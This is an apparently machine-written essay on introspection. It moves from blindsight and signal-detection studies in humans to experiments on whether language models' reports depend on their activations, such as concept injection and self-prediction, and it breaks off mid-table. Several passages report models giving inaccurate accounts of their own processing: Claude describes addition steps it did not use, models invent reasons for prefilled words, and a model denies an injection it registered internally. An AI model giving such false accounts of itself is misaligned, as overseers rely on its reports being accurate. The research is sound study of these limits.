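An injury can also change the brain's wiring. When a man known to researchers as GY was eight, a traffic accident destroyed nearly all of the first visual area on the left side of his brain. He says he lost all vision to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. When researchers flash a bright spot on that side and ask him to press a button if he sees something, he almost never presses it.

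When they make him guess, though, he often does very well. In some conditions he is right nearly every time about which way a spot is moving. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O and horizontal lines from lines at other angles, in a part of his visual field where he said he saw nothing. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named this ability blindsight. The 2026 article *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* still describes it as probably the most spectacular demonstration of unconscious perception.

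In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients do see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing. He thinks they have a very cautious response criterion, meaning they need a strong signal before they report seeing something.

An example shows how much difference a criterion can make. Suppose Ana and Ben each take part in 100 trials with a faint flash and 100 without one, and say each time whether they saw it. Their sensitivity is d′, as before, and the usual measure of their caution is

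c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A c of zero means no preference for either answer, and a positive c means a preference for "no".

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when there is a flash | 31% | 69% |
| Says "yes" when there is no flash | 7% | 31% |
| d′ | −0.50 + 1.48 = 0.98 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| c | 0.99 | 0 |

Ana and Ben are equally sensitive to the flashes, yet Ana says "no" to more than two-thirds of them. Now suppose that each trial has two intervals and they have to say which one contained the flash. They can choose the interval with the stronger signal, so caution no longer matters. On the standard assumptions, someone with a d′ of 1 will be right about 76% of the time. Ana would then appear to have mild blindsight, although she differs from Ben only in how readily she says "yes". The debate between Phillips and Block over unconscious perception is largely about this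 "problem of the criterion".

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion, c, was about 2 on yes-or-no questions, which is about twice as cautious as Ana on this scale. His c was close to zero when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity was consistent across both kinds of question, as Phillips would expect.

Changing the question can also change what a patient reports. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press the button when he was "aware of something" instead of when he saw something. The stimuli were the same, but he now responded across much of his blind area. Weiskrantz had described a similar change in a patient called EY.

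In another experiment, researchers told GY where a black circle would appear. At two of the places, he detected it on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%. He said he was "seeing a lot".

Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, they rely instead on an experiment that made the task harder on the good side of the blindsight patient GY until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so general caution doesn't explain the difference. But his bets there distinguished less well between right and wrong answers.

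Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp. GY may use an odd, faint experience on his blind side and apply a stricter criterion for reporting it. Michel and Lau object that this assumes GY has experiences he doesn't acknowledge, just to explain why he doesn't acknowledge them. They also point out that being aware that something is there differs from being aware of which way it is moving. If GY has only the first kind of awareness, it can't explain how he gets the direction right.

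They also question whether a criterion affects only what people say. The brain might have its own threshold for turning a signal into an experience, and damage might raise it. GY would then have a high c because he really saw less. We can't distinguish this from a reluctance to say yes using the numbers alone.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026), in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, tried to separate what people with healthy vision experience from how readily they report it. Participants either said whether a dim striped patch had appeared or adjusted another patch until its contrast matched what they had seen. They said "present" more often when a cue drew their attention to the place, when patches were more common, and when missing a patch was penalized five times as heavily as a false alarm. But only the cue seemed to change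 how strong the patches looked.

So a shift in criterion can reflect a change in experience or only a change in answers, depending on its cause. Nobody has run this test on GY. His guesses are good evidence that his brain still processes what is on his blind side, but it is unresolved whether he has any experience of it. He sometimes reports awareness there, so his case is poor evidence for a permanent barrier.

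### Masked images

People with undamaged brains can also guess correctly about things they say they didn't perceive. In the 1880s Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on a finger and did better than chance even when they had no confidence in their answers. The problem of the criterion applies to these results too.

Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, designed a test that avoids this problem. Each trial had two intervals, one with a tilted grating between masks and the other with only masks. Nine participants reported a tilt direction for each interval and chose which of the two answers to bet on. If they could perceive the tilt unconsciously, they should have been able to name it while betting at random, because their correct answers would have felt no different from their guesses about the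 interval with no grating.

Instead, people could bet better than chance as soon as they could identify the tilt better than chance. When they were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on the interval with the grating about 69% of the time. A simulated observer that made perfect use of the same noisy signals showed the same gap, so it needn't reflect a failure of awareness. Bets were less accurate because they depend on the noise in both intervals, while naming the tilt depends on the noise in only one.

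In an informal survey by Peters and Lau, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly shown that people can identify stimuli below the threshold of awareness. Phillips argues that researchers should assume all perception is conscious until they have evidence against it.

The betting test has a weakness, however, because a participant might notice that something had flashed, and bet on that interval, without being aware of its tilt. Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, therefore showed two vertical lines, one above the other, in both intervals, but put them slightly out of alignment in only one. The 12 participants said which way the lines were offset and in which interval the offset was easier to see. The results showed some signs of unconscious perception but were inconclusive. A model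 in which people had slightly imperfect conscious access to the signal fitted the results best.

Other evidence comes from priming, in which a hidden image speeds up or slows down the response to a later one. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, found that images people rated as invisible affected only their fast responses, while visible ones affected slow responses as well. They take this as evidence that people hadn't seen the images they rated as invisible. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, point out that those images may only have produced a weaker signal than the visible ones.

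None of these experiments shows that a state is permanently inaccessible, because a slightly longer flash or a later mask would let the same person see the same image. The experiments instead address whether perception can occur without awareness at all.

### People who say they noticed nothing

People who miss a gorilla because they are counting basketball passes seem not to notice it at all. Nartker and colleagues tested whether such people miss as much as they say. In five experiments with about 25,000 people, the researchers asked the usual question about whether anything unusual had appeared, then had everyone, including those who said no, answer questions about it.

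In the first experiment, a red line appeared briefly while people judged which arm of a cross was longer. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 64% of them correctly said whether the line was on the left or right. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

The researchers also asked people who had been shown no extra object whether they had noticed one. In the last experiment, where the extra object was a coloured shape that crossed the screen for five seconds, 7% of these people said yes, compared with 71% of those who had been shown the shape. This gives a c of 0.45, so people were cautious about saying they had noticed something. They may have worried that the experimenter would think they hadn't been concentrating on the task.

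Each person had only one surprise trial, so the results describe groups. A score of 64% could mean that about 27% of the people who denied noticing anything knew where the line was and the rest guessed, or that all of them had a faint impression of it. The effects were much smaller for the moving shape. An unbiased person would have been right about its colour about 52% of the time and about its form 55% of the time, and people did no better than chance at saying which side it was on.

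Correct guesses about a red line show that some information remained, but they are not yet reports of an experience. The researchers say only that this is consistent with partial awareness. Still, the results make "I didn't notice anything" weaker evidence that a person had nothing to report.

### Does experience outrun report?

Ned Block argues that people can experience more than they can report, based partly on Sperling's experiment with twelve letters. When a tone picked out a row, people could name about three of its four letters, so about nine of the twelve must still have been available. Block thinks the best explanation is that people experienced the shapes of most of the letters, as they said they did, but only about four could enter the memory they use for reports.

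Dehaene's group thinks that most of the letters were only preconscious. On another view, people see the exact shapes of a few letters and experience the whole array only vaguely, as a block of letters. Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues found support for this view in 2009, when they secretly replaced some letters with letter-like shapes and people often still believed they had seen only real letters. But participants might have experienced the odd shapes accurately and judged them carelessly.

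Phillips has suggested that the tone may affect the experience itself. The tone comes a fraction of a second after the letters, and a later event can change what people see, as a mask does. People might experience a row in detail because the tone picked it out. If so, we can't infer that they experienced the other rows in the same detail.

Even if Block is right about Sperling's experiment, subjects could have reported any one of the letters, because the tone could have cued any row. Block needs a further argument to show that someone could have an experience she could never report.

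One of Block's examples is a patient called GK, whose brain injury often made him miss things on his left when something else appeared on his right. When he missed a face on his left, he said he had seen nothing there, but the area of his brain that responds to faces was almost as active as when he saw one. Block considers whether GK might have experienced the face without being able to know it.

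Self-reports can't easily settle this. If GK reported seeing the face, his experience would no longer be an example of an unreportable one. If he denied seeing it, he might have had no experience of it, or one he couldn't access. A brain scan wouldn't help much because of Goldman's problem of calibration. Researchers would have chosen which brain activity to look for by studying people who said they saw something, so that activity might indicate experience or something that makes experience reportable.

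Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett concluded in 2011 that science can't study experiences that are cut off from every kind of report and behaviour. Block thinks researchers can choose the theory that best fits all the psychological and biological evidence, even if it implies that some experiences can't be reported by anyone. Scientists accept unobservable things on such grounds, but the current theories conflict on exactly these cases, and the evidence so far isn't clear enough to choose between them.

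### Which claims of permanence survive

Nobody has identified a mental state that no possible mind could report. The claim that human wiring prevents people from reporting some states is much better supported. To make a good case for a particular state, a researcher should show that the information is present and affects the person, and that neither attention nor practice with feedback helps the person report it. Early vision comes closest to meeting this standard. Zhaoping's experiment shows that information about which eye received an image can guide attention when people can't report it, though some caution is needed because a few people report it better than chance.

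Grammar is a weaker example, because researchers don't know how people store it. Stich himself suspected that speakers don't store grammar as a list of rules. If he was right, the woman who rejects "a red big ball" may be unable to introspect the rule because no state in her mind represents it.

Even in early vision, the barrier is permanent only for brains connected as ours are. Training alone is unlikely to remove it, because Churchland's hope that people could learn to introspect far more depends on signals that already reach their judgments. A surgeon might one day connect a device that measured disparity and made the patient's finger tingle. At first, the patient would infer the disparity from the tingle, as she might from a dial. She would report it directly only if the brain's own measurement led to her judgment without her reasoning from the tingle, and no known law of nature forbids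 that.

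## Do a language model's reports about its internal states depend on those states?

Researchers can record and change a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, and check whether the model's reports about itself change as well. This is similar to putting a chosen thought into a person's brain and asking whether she notices it, which no surgeon can yet do.

### Why conversation can't settle the question

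Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of inner life, so a model can write "I feel torn about this" whether or not anything inside it resembles being torn. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but we assume they already had feelings to attach the words to, which we can't assume about a model.

What a model writes about itself also depends on how people set it up. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight small open-weight models. With the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, the models wrote more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel" than they did without it. In three of the models, Maczan could also increase or reduce the disclaimers by changing the activations along a single direction. So neither a model's claim to have feelings nor its denial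 is good evidence by itself of whether it has them.

Sometimes researchers can check a model's account against a record of its computation. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku solved correctly. The model correctly described its intermediate steps for one, which involved the square root of 0.64. For the other, 36 + 59, it described steps it had not used and left out a component that responds to sums near 92. Someone who read only the conversation could not have known which explanation was true.

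### Four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspection. Each rules out a different kind of failure:

1. Accuracy: the description has to be true. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails this test.
2. Grounding: the description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating a phrase from its training.
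3. Internality: the state can't influence the description by way of what the model has already written. Suppose a researcher makes a model keep bringing up the sea, and after a few sentences it remarks that it seems obsessed with the sea. It could have worked this out by reading its own output, as could anyone else.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has to register that it is in the state before it describes it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and continue with "love" only because that has become the likeliest next word.

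A grounded and internal report is roughly equivalent to a person's direct report. Metacognitive representation is a stricter requirement, which a child's "it hurts" might not meet if Wittgenstein was right that the words replace a cry.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tests for the fourth criterion indirectly by asking a model whether it notices an unusual thought. A tendency to write "bread" does not by itself lead to the answer "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests that something in the model has responded to that tendency. Lindsey does not claim to have shown that any model meets the criterion.

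### How concept injection works

A model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers. Lindsey's main experiment uses these lists as follows:

1. He asks the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and records the activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. He does the same with many other words and subtracts their average from the activations for "bread". This leaves a pattern that is distinctive of bread.
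3. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. On injection trials, he adds the pattern to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer. On control trials, he adds nothing.

The injection changes the activations from h to

h′ = h + αv

where v is the pattern and α is the strength. To take a tiny example, suppose a layer had only three numbers. If they were (4, 1, 0) for "bread" and averaged (1, 1, 2) for other words, v would be (3, 0, −2). At a strength of 2, the researcher would add (6, 0, −4) to whatever the model was computing. The layers of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models in this research, have 4,096 numbers each.

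The text is the same on injection and control trials, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the injection. Lindsey knows which pattern he added without relying on the model's report, which avoids part of Goldman's problem of calibration. He still has to assume that the pattern works inside the model as a thought about bread. The main evidence for this is that a strong enough injection makes the model write about bread.

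### Results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model wrote coherently, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before it mentioned the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Neither model reported an injected thought on any of 100 control trials.

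Most injections therefore failed. Weak ones usually went unreported, while very strong ones dominated the answer, so that an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". After one injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything but was clearly affected: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The lack of false alarms suggests that the models had a cautious response criterion. If their true false-alarm rate were 1%, a hit rate of 20% would give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.6. They would then be better than Ana at detecting the signal, but with an even stricter criterion for reporting it. The comparison is rough because Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model also identified the right concept.

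The models also needed a prompt that described what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

### Telling thoughts from text, and intended words from accidents

An injection might make a model misread its input, as though the word "bread" were in the text. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept while they processed it. He asked them either to name the word they were thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both. All the Claude models he tested scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

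The injection therefore does not have to replace the text. However, it already makes the injected word more likely, much as in the "love" example, so a model naming that word when asked what it is thinking about is weaker evidence that it noticed anything. The result also depended on wording, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. Lindsey asked models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word into the reply on the model's behalf, a technique called prefilling. When he asked whether the model had meant to write that word, it typically said it was an accident.

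Lindsey then added the pattern for the prefilled word to the model's activations from before that word appeared. Opus 4.1 denied choosing the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right pattern after the prefilled word.

The model's answer about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. Those activations may have contained something like a plan for what to write next, which the model compared with the word in the text. But the injection might only have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, in which case the model could have judged that the word fitted without consulting anything like an intention.

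### Does an injection just produce "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, they injected patterns into the model while it processed a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. The strongest injections at the first layer moved the model's scores towards "yes" and away from "no" on 97% of trials, which looked like excellent detection.

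They then asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The same injections moved these answers towards "yes" by an average of 3.22 points on the model's internal scale, compared with 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore entirely due to a general push towards "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar test of other open-weight models and also argues that these models do not meet the requirements for introspection.

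A general push can't explain everything the small model did. Hahami and colleagues also showed it ten sentences, injected a pattern into one of them, and asked which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the one with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They moved the injection from sentence to sentence, so a preference for a particular sentence or position can't explain these results. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the pattern beyond the early layers.

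In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials.

At many layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injected thoughts at the same layer. So a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions explains some of these large models' reports, but probably not all.

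### Noticing that something is odd, and guessing what

Lederman and Mahowald also looked at the models' wrong answers when naming the injected concept. About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Wrong answers tended to be common words for pleasant, concrete things, whatever the injected concept. If a model had detected something about the content of an injection, we would expect its mistakes to be related to that content, such as "river" for "ocean".

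The researchers then tried to influence detection and naming separately. In the usual script, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." When they replaced this with the injected word, such as "Bread.", Qwen named the right concept up to 18 percentage points more often, but its detection rate rose by at most 11 points. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at the later layers.

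Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, while it named the injected concept correctly only after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. The continuing injection then makes the concept word more and more likely, and the model sometimes eventually writes it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent a plausible explanation for their own behaviour.

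If this is right, these models can detect a state but can't apply the right concept to it, much like Churchland's imagined patient who regains her sense of touch.

This also makes Lindsey's 20% better evidence that Opus detected injections than that it identified them. He required Opus to report a thought before mentioning the concept, but Opus could have noticed something odd first and then written the right word because of the injection. Lederman and Mahowald did not test Claude, so Claude might still name concepts differently. However, a variant of Opus 4 trained to refuse less often sometimes reported thoughts on control trials, and its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant".

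Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a smaller Qwen model could register an injection internally while denying it in its answers. Counting "yes" answers may therefore understate what a model detects.

### Tampering inside, or strange input?

In Lindsey's design, a model's activations are unusual on exactly the trials in which someone has tampered with them. A model that detects only that something is unusual will therefore do as well as one that detects the tampering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguished these two abilities by adding trials in which they made the prompt strange but did not tamper with the activations. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

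Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention. But they also often reported an injected thought on the trials with the strange text. They may have had no better option, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that the text had been manipulated. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did well with two options and failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported any intervention.

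These results are good evidence that the three models were not detecting tampering as such, but weaker evidence against introspection in general. Nichols and Stich argued that people detect their own beliefs and desires but have to work out what caused them. A woman with a tune in her head can report the tune without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or made it up. Similarly, a model that correctly registered a preoccupation with bread might be wrong about whether it came from the prompt or an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could fail in this way.

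But this defence works only if the model detects the preoccupation, and the "apple" answers suggest that large open-weight models often detect only that something is unusual. Whether that counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states, as well as being affected by them. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be very reliable without representing its own states as states.

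### Learning to label one's own activations

Injected states are artificial, so Li and colleagues tested whether models could report the activations that ordinary sentences produce. Their method resembles Kamiya's experiments with the alpha rhythm. They gave a model a series of short sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's own activations:

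s = w · h

Here h is the average of the model's activations while it processes the sentence, w is a direction the researchers chose, and s measures how far h lies along w. The researchers gave a sentence one label if s was high and another if it was low. After seeing these labeled examples, the model had to label a new sentence.

The researchers chose some directions for their meaning. The clearest of these was the one that best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. They chose others by how much the activations varied along them, using a standard method called principal component analysis. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

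Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and best, and did better on components that varied a lot than on those that varied little. It always did worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them.

The sentence itself may reveal the correct label. "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something immoral, so a model can learn to label it using only the activations that represent its meaning. In one test of this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before finding a direction that matched them. The resulting direction was still a real one in the model's activations, but it was unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

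They also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples, to predict the labels based on the principal components. The classifiers received only the numbers that represent the input words before the model's layers process them, and they predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The shuffled labels alone would not be decisive, because a model might have access to meaningful directions but not to arbitrary ones. The classifiers are stronger evidence, since they are like the observers who matched Nisbett and Bellows's participants without seeing the job applicant's file. The task therefore doesn't show that the model has privileged access, but it doesn't rule it out either, because different methods can be equally accurate. If the model and the classifiers also made the same mistakes, that would be better evidence that they used the same clues.

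Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a task from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). In that task, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France was Rome rather than Paris. The model had to label how strongly its activations favoured one of the answers. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the learned fact and 54% for the false claim. Classifiers given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

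Li and colleagues also asked models to change their activations, for example by writing a sentence that would earn a particular label. A model could do this without access to its activations by writing about something immoral, just as a person in an alpha experiment could relax without sensing her alpha. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises this objection, and *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments to distinguish three possibilities. A model might choose its sentences using clues in the conversation, choose them using access to its activations, or alter how it processes a sentence that another model wrote. Only the last two would be control of its own activations.

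### Tracing a report through the model

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) traces how injecting a concept into a language model leads to a report. The researchers showed a model ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its answer, so the model had no earlier output to learn from.

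The table gives results for three open-weight models, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing at random among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The earlier objections apply less to this task, because an injection of "bread" gives the model no reason to write "6", and a general push towards "yes" would not help it choose between ten positions. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not let the models find the position. Putting the concept word into the text instead of injecting it did not work well either.

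Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced the answer. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran the same text with and without an injection, then replaced the output of selected heads in one run with the same heads' output from the other.

Two groups of attention heads affected the model's reports in different ways. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position. Replacing their output with their output from a run with an injection made the model more likely to report a position even when nothing had been injected. Restoring their normal output after a real injection made it more likely to answer "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly influenced which position the model reported.

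To check this division, the researchers set the gate heads' output to what it had been with an injection at one position, and the router heads' output to what it had been with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3% to 5%. The reports therefore depended causally on identifiable internal processes, and whether a model reported an injection was partly separate from where it located the injection.

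Models located some concepts better than others, but not mainly because the disturbance was larger. In Qwen, the largest relevant change was about 1.2 times as large for the well-located concepts, but the gate heads responded to it 1.8 times as strongly. A model may therefore miss a large change because its gate heads are poorly matched to it.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's report can depend on its internal state without help from its text. But the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the results don't show how well the models would do with concepts in general. Llama also reported a position on most of its control trials when the labels were shuffled digits. And the gate heads might work much like the program that prints a warning when activations exceed a certain size, so the study doesn't settle whether the models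 represent their own states.

### Which models the evidence covers

In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviews a year of research on concept injection and reruns existing experiments on many open-weight models. He also examines how training models to deny having mental states affects their answers, and tests several explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations account for much of what looks like introspection. He thinks this generally undermines the case that language models introspect but doesn't settle the matter.

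Shiller's conclusion seems right for the simple question "Do you detect an injected thought?" In Llama 3.1 8B, a general push towards "yes" fully explains the answers. In larger open-weight models, some detection remains after correcting for that push, but the models often guess the concept and can't reliably tell an injection from a strange prompt. But tests that ask for the injection's location show that even small models can give reports that depend on a change in their activations, at least for suitable concepts and layers.

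The best evidence that a model can both detect an injection and name its content comes from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which succeeded about one time in five. Researchers outside Anthropic can't inject patterns into these models, so Singh and colleagues could not give them the test with strange prompts. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with access to such models to show that these models differ from the open-weight ones. Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so he could not test whether later models do better.

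Nearly all of the causal evidence concerns states that experimenters created by adding a pattern to the model's activations. A model that detected every injected pattern might still have no access to most of its ordinary states. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether a model's report that it is unsure of an answer, or finds a problem interesting, depends on a corresponding internal state.

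## Which internal states can a language model report, and what keeps others out?

When researchers inject a concept into a model, they know what it should report. They don't know this for states that arise without intervention, so they often compare the model's answers with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Bellows did with their participants. If a second model answers the same questions equally well from the same evidence, the first model's answers are not evidence of privileged access.

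### Future behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its answer would be "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time on new sets of questions, up from 32.6%.

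The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted them with 31.8% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with extra training that contained no questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they depended at least partly on how the model now worked.

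Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models couldn't predict the length of their own responses or name the main character of a story they would write, since they can't compose a whole story before the first word of a reply. The process resembles the transparency method, because the model determines what it would say by, in effect, answering the question, though this doesn't show why it would give that answer.

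The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a user's hints or doubts would sway the model's answer, even though self-knowledge would be more useful there. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

A model might also predict itself well without any special access. Someone who predicts other people's choices by imagining her own will be most accurate about people who resemble her, and so most accurate of all about herself. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them. He attributes this to their privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but doesn't think it shows that they are aware of their own processing.

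Later results conflict. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in various ways. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24, even when they saw the exact test questions. When they saw a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same record. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would change their answers, but each could learn to predict the other just as well. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models are also no better at estimating their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) than at estimating another model's.

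*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than other models' explanations, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models came from different families, so this may be another effect of similarity.

### Knowledge of language

To control for similarity, researchers need an outsider that is almost identical to the model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) included pairs of models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

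Researchers can measure the probability a language model assigns to a sentence without asking the model about it. Song and colleagues did this for pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared the probabilities with each model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

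The models' answers and their probabilities both usually favored the grammatical sentence. But on sentence pairs where some models disagreed, how strongly a model's answers favored one sentence correlated only weakly with how strongly its probabilities did, never above 0.25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a string of random words with no correct continuation.

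This test is strict because if two models have nearly the same probabilities, even perfect access would give each only a small advantage in reporting its own. The models also had no training in self-report, which Binder's models had needed. Still, the weak correlations suggest that models answer questions about grammar using something other than the knowledge they write with. They could be drawing on the many discussions of grammar in their training text.

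This result makes it risky to treat a model's judgments about language the way linguists treat people's. When a native speaker says that "a red big ball" sounds odd, linguists take her judgment as evidence of the grammar she uses. A model's judgment may be just as correct without being evidence of the grammar it uses.

### Decision weights

Choices offer a better test of self-report, because researchers can give a model preferences that nobody could guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, for features such as ceiling height, and used the weights to generate 50 choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000 choices without showing the models the weights.

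The researchers used new choices to work out which weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to choose on a character's behalf but to report only how heavily it was weighting each feature. They then trained it to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. Finally, they tested it on new characters for whom it had learned no special preferences. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

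| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
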